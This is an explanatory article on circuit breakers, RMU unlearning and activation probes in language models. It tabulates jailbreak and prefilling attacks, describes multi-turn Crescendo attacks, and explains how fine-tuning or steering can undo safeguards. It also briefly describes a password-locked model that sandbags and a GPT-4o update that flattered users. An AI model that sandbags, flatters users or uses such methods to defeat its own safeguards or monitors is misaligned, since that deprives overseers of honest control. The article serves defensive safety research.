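# Circuit breakers and representation-level unlearning in language models, and how fine-tuning undoes them

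## Background: suppressing what a language model knows or does

Circuit breakers and representation-level unlearning are two closely related ways of making a language model safer after its main training. Both work on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes in turning a prompt into an answer. A developer trains the model a little further so that its activations on harmful material no longer lead to a usable answer, while its activations on other material stay close to what they were. The resulting models withstand many hostile prompts and lose little general ability, but a short run of further training usually brings back the suppressed behaviour or knowledge, sometimes even when the training text is unrelated to it.

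The main methods date from 2024. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. A few months later, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to harmful answers in general with representation rerouting (RR).

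### What training changes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that Zou and colleagues used, has 32. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers (4,096 in this model), usually called its *representation* but also its hidden activation or hidden state. A layer multiplies the incoming representations by large tables of stored numbers called *weights*, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes the result on. The model has about eight billion weights. Representations differ from prompt to prompt, while the weights stay the same until someone trains or edits the model.

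Training moves the weights in small gradient steps. The developer picks a *loss*, a number that is low when the model does what the developer wants. In ordinary training it is low when the model gives high probability to the token that really came next. For a batch of examples the computer works out the gradient, meaning how fast the loss would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

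$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here θ is all the weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge, repeats this step over trillions of tokens. *Fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to an already trained model, usually with far less text. Safety training is mostly fine-tuning, and the most common way to undo it is more fine-tuning.

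Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, take fewer resources to train. They leave a weight matrix W frozen and learn a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The correction can change W only along a few directions, but that is often enough to change behaviour a great deal. Zou and colleagues installed their circuit breakers with LoRA adapters, and anyone who has the weights can train another adapter on top.

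An output-level method computes its loss from the probabilities of the text the model produces, a representation-level method computes it from hidden activations, and a weight-space method constrains where the weights end up or how the loss behaves when someone changes them. In all three, the gradient steps change only the weights. A representation-level method therefore changes the weights that produce an activation but cannot fix the activation in place, since later training can change those weights again.

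### Who can change a model

Most people use a model only by sending it text and getting text back. An attacker with only this access has to find a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the model to do something it was trained to refuse. The developer filters inputs and outputs, watches for misuse, and can close accounts.

A fine-tuning service lets a customer alter a model and use the result without holding its weights. The customer uploads examples, and the developer runs the gradient steps on its own machines. The developer can inspect the data and test the altered model. Li and colleagues suggest that it could also run unlearning after the customer's training and before serving the model. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an open problem, and several of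 the tampering attacks it cites used such services.

A user who has a model's weights can easily switch off external filters, and nobody monitors how they use the model. They can also weaken its safety training by fine-tuning it, pruning its weights, merging it with other models or steering its activations. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their own method does not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public.

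That admission matters more now than it did in 2024, because the models people can download are close to the best ones on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking the leading open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of benchmark results, and finding the day a public closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend on the date, since a gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. They also exclude models the labs haven't released. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since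 January 2026 at four months.

Some of the abilities covered by an index of general ability can be used for harm, although the index does not measure danger. An October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes.

A developer who finds a safety problem in a closed model can withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month from one site. OpenAI could stop offering it but could not recall the copies people already had. Any safeguard in an open-weight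 model must therefore be in the weights at release and withstand methods that nobody has invented yet.

Researchers disagree about whether that is achievable. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing it laborious. They are unsure whether even this can be done to a useful degree, since an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. One reason to study the question anyway is that there are few measurements. As of March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it against adversarial fine-tuning before release.

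### A behaviour and a body of knowledge

A developer may want to suppress a model's behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, or its knowledge, such as hazardous biology. The two are easy to confuse, but a model that refuses every question about enhancing a virus may still contain all the facts needed to answer, and a clever prompt may then extract them. Li and colleagues therefore argue for removing the knowledge itself, so that a jailbreak cannot expose it.

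Knowledge is harder to isolate, however. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that a model might rebuild a deleted capability from harmless facts that remain, such as by working out a chemical synthesis from general chemistry. Much of the knowledge is also dual-use, so removing it hinders defenders and medical researchers. They regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning, because it requires the developer to remove particular records rather than control a general capability.

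Much of the vocabulary comes from work on privacy. The *forget set* is the text whose effect the developer wants to suppress, and the *retain set* is text on which the model should stay unchanged. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, fine-tuned a model on 20 questions and answers about each, and then tested unlearning methods on removing 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these authors exist nowhere else, a model trained only on the retain set provides an exact standard for how the unlearned model should behave.

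That standard can't be applied to hazardous knowledge, because nobody can list every sentence in a web-sized corpus that taught a model virology. The forget set is instead a sample that stands in for the whole domain. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind their test questions, but not the questions themselves. For cybersecurity, they used passages from GitHub. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia. They had also prepared retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but found that unlearning worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, since similar text let the model relearn what they were removing.

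### Reading WMDP and MMLU scores

Most of this research measures hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li and colleagues published it with 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To keep the benchmark from being a hazard itself, the questions avoid the most dangerous information and ask about its precursors, neighbours and components. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help one, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

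MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has the same four-choice format as WMDP and covers 57 subjects from school to professional level. Researchers report MMLU scores alongside WMDP scores to show how much unlearning reduced the model's general knowledge.

For both tests, Li and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and count the highest as its answer, so a refusal cannot lower the score. Guessing gives 25%, so the margin above 25% matters more than the raw score. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 63.7% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning and 31.2% after RMU. Its raw score fell by about half, but its margin above chance fell by 84%, from 38.7 points to 6.2. With 1,273 questions, random guessing will usually score between about 22.6% and 27.4%, so 31.2% is still above chance. Some of the remaining margin may not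 reflect knowledge, since the wording of certain WMDP questions gives the answer away.

A model that has lost its general abilities would also score 25%, so that score has to be read alongside the model's MMLU score. Zephyr-7B's MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, which suggests that RMU left its general abilities largely intact. But the average can hide losses in particular subjects. On MMLU's virology questions, the same model fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what it would score by guessing.

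### Training on the output, and its limits

The standard safeguard against harmful requests is refusal training. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which a harmful request meets a refusal, or on human judgements of which of two answers is better. For unlearning, the simplest output-level method is gradient ascent, which turns ordinary training round and lowers the probability of the forget-set text. *Gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set, to hold the rest of the model in place:

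$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

where π_θ(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x. The version in *R-TOFU* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning models, uses the whole forget set but only a random sample of the retain set, which saves computation.

The trouble is in the forget term, which has no floor. A probability can always get smaller, and its logarithm then falls without limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed what follows when gradient ascent runs alone: forgetting improves briefly, then general ability drops to zero and the model writes gibberish. The push on an example does not weaken once the model has forgotten it. Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with its original self, π_ref:

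$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

If r is the ratio inside the brackets, the NPO gradient step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start of training, when r is 1. With β set to 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, so examples the model has already forgotten have little further effect on training. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. With a retain term added, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half of the TOFU data, while earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth.

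NPO made output-level unlearning more stable, but earlier methods had performed poorly. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and gradient difference miss TOFU's threshold for forgetting at every size of forget set. Li and colleagues tested LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on uninformative answers, on the WMDP benchmark. Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology knowledge fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. Li and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they did not include NPO in the comparison.

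Refusal training had a different weakness. Zou and colleagues found that the refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of plain harmful requests, but with 84.9% when the attacker also supplied the opening words of the answer. This suggests that much of the refusal depended on how the answer began. Training against a known attack helped mainly with that attack. A Mistral model trained to resist GCG, an automated search for strings that break refusals, complied with 7.8% of requests under GCG and 68.7% under jailbreaks from another automated pipeline.

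Zou and colleagues argued that output-level training teaches a model to enter a refusing state but leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful text, so an attack can reach them just by getting past the refusal. Countless prompts might do this. The harmful states seemed to be a smaller target and not to depend on the prompt, so they applied the loss to those states.

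## Representation rerouting: how a circuit breaker is trained

Nobody can list in advance the activations that lead to harmful text, so Zou and colleagues used the original model's representations as the reference. Representation rerouting starts with a frozen original model and a copy with LoRA adapters, and trains only the adapters. The loss compares the representations that the two models compute for the same text. Training turns the copy's representations away from the original's on harmful text and keeps them close to the original's on other text.

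Zou and colleagues compared the versions at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every linear layer from 0 to 20. In Llama-3-8B, the layers above 20 kept their old weights and turned representations into words as before. But on harmful text they no longer received the representations that had led to a harmful answer, so the model produced nonsense or a refusal. Training ran for 150 steps in batches of 16 and took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

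### The rerouting loss

Take one token of harmful text at one of the chosen layers. If h_orig is the frozen model's representation of it and h_cb is the copy's, the rerouting loss is

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h_{\mathrm{orig}} \cdot h_{\mathrm{cb}}}{\lVert h_{\mathrm{orig}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{cb}}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

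Two numbers per token are enough to see how this works. Suppose the original representation is (3, 4):

| Copy's representation | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.07 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

Without the ReLU, training would continue past the right angle until the copy's vector pointed the opposite way. That would be a poor target because later layers take dot products between the representation and their own weights, so an opposite vector would still give them a strong signal. If one row of those weights is (3, 4), the original vector (3, 4) gives 25 and the opposite vector (−3, −4) gives −25, an equally strong signal with the opposite sign. The orthogonal vector (4, −3) gives 0, which removes the signal along this direction. This fits the goal of Zou and colleagues,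 who wanted the new representation to be as unhelpful as possible to the process that writes harmful text.

Stopping at zero also bounds the loss from below, which gradient ascent does not do. A token whose similarity has reached zero contributes no gradient, so only the retain text and the tokens whose representations still resemble the originals affect training.

However, a loss of zero does not prove that the information is gone. Changing (3, 4) to (4, −3) rotates the vector by 90 degrees, and a later layer could recover the original exactly by rotating it back. The loss also does not determine what the new representation will be. If each token's representation has 4,096 numbers, the vectors orthogonal to the original fill a 4,095-dimensional space and can have any length.

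*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) gives an example of an ability that survived rerouting. The experiment used a password-locked model, one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, and rerouted its representations of prompts without the password. The loss function was the same one used to reroute representations of harmful content. With the password, accuracy stayed within 0.04 of the ceiling set by the base model. Removing the rerouting adapter returned the model to its earlier password-locked state.

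### The retain loss and the schedule

Training on the rerouting loss alone could displace everything the model represents, harmless text included. The retain loss prevents this by measuring how far the copy has moved on text that should not change:

$$L_r = \lVert h_{\mathrm{orig}} - h_{\mathrm{cb}} \rVert_2$$

This is the straight-line distance in the last column of the table. It is stricter than cosine similarity because it measures differences in length as well as direction. The vector (6, 8) points the same way as (3, 4) but is 5 away from it, so the copy would incur a loss if it doubled a representation on retain text.

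The full loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change during training:

$$L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, \qquad c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α is the overall strength, which was 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral. With α = 10 and T = 100, the rerouting coefficient c_s is 10 at step 0, 7.5 at step 50 and 5 at step 100. The retain coefficient c_r rises from 0 to 2.5 to 5 over the same steps, and the two always add up to α.

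The order makes sense because an adapter's correction starts at zero. Before training, the copy and the original are therefore identical, so every cosine is 1 and every retain distance is 0. There is nothing to protect until rerouting starts to change the model. Even when the coefficients are equal at the end, the two losses may not have equal influence, because the rerouting loss for a token cannot exceed 1, while the retain distance has no upper limit.

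### Choosing the text

To build their forget set, which they call the circuit breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They planned to test on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, so they discarded every example whose wording overlapped too much with a HarmBench request. This filter removes near-copies, but a differently worded request on the same subject can pass it. The retain set combined UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, with XSTest, whose harmless questions look dangerous.

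Llama-3 needed two additions because it had already learned to refuse. When it processes a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, the request may put it in a refusing state, whose representations differ from those that produce harmful text. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from some examples, leaving only the answer. The model then processes harmful text with no cue to refuse, much as it would after a successful jailbreak.

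The retain set also includes refusals of harmful requests. The rerouting loss covers the request as well as the answer, so training on it could easily damage the model's ordinary refusals too. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained with the same two losses and a third of their own in *X-Boundary*, argue that including refusals also affects where harmful representations go. One loss drives these representations away from their old position and the other holds refusals in place, so most of the harmful representations end up as refusals. This would explain why a rerouted model often declines politely, even though the loss only requires the new representations to be at a right angle to the old ones.

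Zou and colleagues ran ablations, removing or replacing one component of the recipe at a time. With the full recipe, six attacks on Llama-3 had an average success rate of 2.5%. Leaving out the answers that lacked requests raised the rate to 5.8%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it to 0.6%, but also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of how well it follows instructions in conversation, below the full recipe's 8.0.

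The subject matter of the harmful examples also affected which requests the model resisted. Zou and colleagues trained a separate Llama-3 model on each of six categories of harm, and each model best resisted requests in its own category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better to the other categories than training on cybercrime.

Lu and colleagues found a sharper trade-off when they extended the training data to longer conversations. They applied circuit breaking to Qwen2.5-7B-Chat and attacked it with ActorAttack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns. With single-turn training data, the attack succeeded 63% of the time, down from 76% for the original model. Adding harmful multi-turn conversations cut this to 15.5% but raised the model's refusals of harmless prompts on one benchmark from 6.7% to 34%. They reduced these refusals to 5.3% by adding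 harmless questions on sensitive subjects to the retain set, along with a loss that separates those questions from refusals. ActorAttack then succeeded 17.5% of the time.

Changing the loss gave less clear-cut results. Zou and colleagues replaced the rerouting loss with that of RMU, which pushes representations towards a fixed random vector, and training on Llama-3 did not converge. A version with a new random vector at every step did converge if the vector's entries were all positive, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, against 2.5% for rerouting. On Mistral, the RMU loss trained normally and gave a lower attack success rate than rerouting, 2.8% against 7.0%, but also a lower MT-Bench score, 7.1 against 7.5. The Llama-3 failure is therefore evidence about only one loss in one set-up. Zou and colleagues note that RMU needs extensive tuning of the target vector's length, and they claim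 stability as the main advantage of the cosine loss.

### Results in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested each model in ten settings, nine attacks and one set of plain requests. A classifier judged whether the model had complied, and they checked its judgements by hand. The figures are percentages of harmful requests that succeeded:

| Setting | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
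|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilled opening of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
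| Steered activations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

AutoDAN, TAP-T and PAIR generate jailbreak prompts automatically. Instead of words, the embedding attack feeds the model vectors tuned to make it comply, and the steering attack adds a chosen direction to the model's activations while it answers. Both of these attacks need access to the model's internals. Zou and colleagues used none of the nine attacks in training, but they did use fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to help choose their settings.

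Prefilling, one of the strongest attacks on both original models, now succeeded less than 5% of the time. PAIR was the most effective attack on the rerouted Mistral model and still succeeded on nearly a quarter of requests, far more than the model's low average would suggest. The Mistral model trained specifically against GCG resisted that attack better than the rerouted model did. It also did better on translated requests, complying with 4.7% of them. But its average compliance rate over all ten settings was much worse, at 31.7%, and its MT-Bench score was 6.0.

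Rerouting reduced general ability only slightly. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3. The largest drop on any one of these was about two points, on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

The drawback of rerouting was easier to see in refusals. On 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, and Llama-3's rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Both rerouted models still refused far less often than Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which refused 20.6% of the same requests.

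Zou and colleagues also presented Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combined circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. It complied with no requests in nine of the ten settings and with 7.9% of requests under the embedding attack, and it scored higher than the original Llama-3 on the ability tests. Because Cygnet used several methods together, we can't tell from these results how much rerouting contributed.

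Two further experiments took the method beyond text chat. In one, Zou and colleagues rerouted the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a model that accepts pictures, and tested it on 133 harmful requests, each paired with a picture whose pixels they had altered to push the model towards compliance. The original model complied with 91% of these requests and the rerouted one with 14.3%. Instructing the original model to refuse unsafe questions cut compliance from 77.4% to 12% when the pictures were unaltered, but with altered pictures the instructed model complied with 96.2% of requests. The rerouted model's scores on two tests of image understanding stayed within half a point of the original's.

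The other experiment tested agents, which are models that act by calling software functions, such as one that sends an email. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions. Llama-3 carried out 58% of them before rerouting and 8% after. When the attacker forced the reply to begin with a function's name, it carried out 82% before and 14% after. Performance on a benchmark of ordinary function calls rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

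All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, and the recipe did not work on every later type of model. Lu and colleagues applied circuit breaking to two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The share of HarmBench requests that succeeded fell only from 55.4% to 52.8% in one model and from 60.4% to 57.9% in the other. They suspect that reasoning models arrange their representations differently. Their own method, which adds the separation loss, lowered the rates to 13.3% and 20.8%, so the problem was apparently with the recipe and not the general approach.

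### What happens inside a rerouted model

To check whether the loss worked as intended, which benchmark scores don't show, Zou and colleagues plotted the cosine similarity between the original and rerouted Llama-3's representations at each token. They had prefilled the opening of an answer that gave instructions for making a drug. At layer 5, the two models' representations stayed nearly identical. From layer 10, the first layer the loss targeted, the similarity changed sharply while the model was still reading the prefilled words.

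The vectors at layer 20 also often became much longer once the breaker had activated. Nothing in training rewarded this growth, but the loss allowed it because cosine similarity ignores length.

In one example with Mistral, the prefilled text spelled the drug's name with hyphens between the letters, and the displacement came later, after the model had started writing. Zou and colleagues report that a model under attack commonly begins a harmful answer, then lapses into meaningless text before revealing anything useful. The example shows that disguising a word can at least delay the defence, though it did not defeat it here.

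### Monitoring without rerouting

If harmful activations are so distinctive, a developer could detect them and stop the answer. This can be done with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's representations without changing the model. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the circuit-breaker paper, writing online as Dan H, told a critic that the team had considered detection but had not yet tested it, and that it might perform about as well.

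Zou and colleagues compared rerouting with probes trained on the same harmful and harmless text. They applied the probes to every token of an answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token scored above a threshold. They set the threshold so that the probes stopped about as many harmless answers as the rerouted model refused. On Llama-3, the average success rate over plain requests and four attacks was 32.6% for the unprotected model, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural-network probe, and 3.1% with rerouting. On Mistral, the neural-network probe came closer to rerouting, at 14.3% against 11.2%, and did better than rerouting on hand-written jailbreaks and the embedding attack.

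Rerouting outperformed the probes, but by a modest margin given how much simpler a probe is. Zou and colleagues point out that the attackers in this test neither knew about the probes nor optimised against them, so the figures may overstate how well the probes work.

Google has since put probes into use in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the Google DeepMind work that informed these probes. They found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, so they designed new versions to handle both. The best of these roughly matched a language model used as a classifier, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

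More recent probes read whole sessions of agent work. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 parameters for Reflection AI's model Beam. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a full language model to read the text. In replays of recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Replays cannot test how attackers would respond once they knew about the probe.

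For a company running its own model, monitoring is a serious alternative to rerouting. It offers little protection once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can switch off a probe as easily as any external filter. Removing a circuit breaker requires changing the weights, since it is part of them.

### Is the method attack-agnostic?

Zou and colleagues call their method attack-agnostic because they think that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it" and that harmful outputs form a well-defined set that a developer can cover. This claim depends on several assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

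One assumption is that the representations of harmful text can be distinguished from those of harmless text. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, trained a classifier to distinguish tokens in the circuit breaker set from tokens in the retain set. Its accuracy on held-out examples was 99.7% for the original Llama-3 and 99.9% for the rerouted model. But the two sets differ in subject as well as in harmfulness. Harmless answers about dangerous subjects, such as the effects of methamphetamine on the body, are harder to distinguish from harmful text, and Lu and colleagues found that circuit breaking left some of these mixed in with the harmful ones.

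The representations must also stay similar whichever prompt leads to them. They cannot be strictly independent of the prompt, because each one also carries information from it. In practice, though, prompts in the ten settings usually could not move a harmful answer out of the region that training displaced.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the rerouted Llama-3 with Crescendo, an attack that opens with innocent questions and builds on the model's own replies. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, as judged by another language model. The researchers then carried out five successful attacks by hand. For each, they kept the final harmful answer the same and varied how much of the preceding conversation they included in the model's input. The more they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the classifier labelled harmful. Pasting the whole conversation into a single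 prompt gave nearly the same result, so the effect came from the content of the earlier text rather than its division into turns.

The experiment with six categories of harm suggests that the set of harmful outputs is less well defined than the argument requires. Protection weakened when the training and test categories were far apart, and developers cannot be sure they have anticipated every category.

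Displacing a representation helps only if the attacker cannot move it back. The embedding and steering attacks came closest to testing this, and they succeeded against the rerouted Llama-3 about 9% of the time. Both aimed to make the model comply, not to reverse the rerouting, so an attack designed to reverse it might succeed more often.

The training is "attack-agnostic" in that it needs no examples of jailbreaks, but how well the trained model resists still depends on the attack.

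### What the tests left out

Zou and colleagues acknowledged that they had concentrated on single-turn conversations and that the method addresses only content a model should never produce. It would not help, for instance, against an altered picture that makes an image classifier give the wrong label, since no label is harmful in itself. Later testing with prompts alone found weaknesses that the ten settings had not revealed.

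The paper does not discuss fine-tuning as an attack or test it. In its tests, attackers could choose the prompt, the input embeddings, the first words of the answer and a direction to add to the activations, but they could not change the weights. The paper nonetheless describes circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. In the same online exchange, Dan H described them more cautiously, saying that unlearning would delete a concept, while circuit-breaking puts "an internal tripwire around it". Tests with fixed weights can show that the tripwire works, but not how much further training would disable it.

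## Other ways to displace representations

The rerouting loss penalises a harmful representation for pointing in its old direction but does not specify a new one. RMU instead pulls the representation of every token in forget-set text towards a single fixed vector. Later methods used other targets or applied the loss to other parts of the model.

### RMU: steering towards a random vector

Before training starts, Li and colleagues draw a vector u. They pick each of its entries at random between 0 and 1 and scale the result to length 1. Multiplying u by a coefficient c gives the target. If h(t) is the trained model's representation of token t at a chosen layer ℓ, and a forget text has n tokens, the forget loss is

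$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the frozen original model's representation of the same token:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert h(t) - h_{\text{orig}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

A two-number example shows how much RMU differs from rerouting. If the original representation is (3, 4), u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 10, the target is (8, 6). The vector (4, −3) is at right angles to the original, so its rerouting loss is 0, but its RMU loss is 4² + 9² = 97. The target itself has an RMU loss of 0, but its cosine similarity with the original is 0.96, so its rerouting loss is close to the maximum. When vectors have thousands of entries, a random target will rarely be this close to the original direction, but the RMU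 loss does not prevent it.

An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered forget text in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that CUT worked because it made the activations longer, and that a random direction did just as well. They suggest that later layers process these longer activations poorly. The random directions are also similar to one another. All the entries of u are positive, so two vectors drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

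RMU changes very little of the model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Li and colleagues compute the loss at one layer, ℓ, and update only the MLP weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ. They set ℓ to 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and to 15 for Yi-34B. The best coefficients varied widely. The best c was 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two models, and the best α ranged from 350 to 1,600.

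### What RMU removed, and what fine-tuning restored

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity together. These are the scores before and after. WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, and MT-Bench is out of 10:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
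| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Two rival methods adapted from image classification did far worse on Zephyr. SCRUB lowered the biology score to 43.8% but cut the MT-Bench score to 1.43, which means the model could barely hold a conversation. SSD left the biology score at 50.2% and lowered MMLU to 40.7%.

RMU's effect extended to questions outside the benchmark. While writing WMDP, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU.

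RMU also lowered scores in neighbouring subjects that the developers wanted to keep. On MMLU's computer security questions, Yi fell from 84% to 46% and Mixtral from 80% to 58%, although neither lost more than six points on college computer science. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr unlearn international and professional law. Its score on jurisprudence, which they had meant to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%.

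Li and colleagues themselves wrote that because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". To check, they unlearned cybersecurity in Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set until its loss levelled off. Its WMDP score recovered, though the published recovery curve comes from the first release of the method. Because the forget set contains relevant facts, the experiment cannot show whether the model regained old knowledge or learned the material again.

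### The coefficient and the layer

Differences in the length of representations explain the large differences in c. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, kept c at 6.5 in Zephyr-7B and varied the target layer from the third to the last. RMU worked up to about layer 10 and failed from layer 11 onwards. In the early layers, representations of forget text started out shorter than 6.5, and training stretched them towards the target. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and hardly changed, so the forget loss did not converge.

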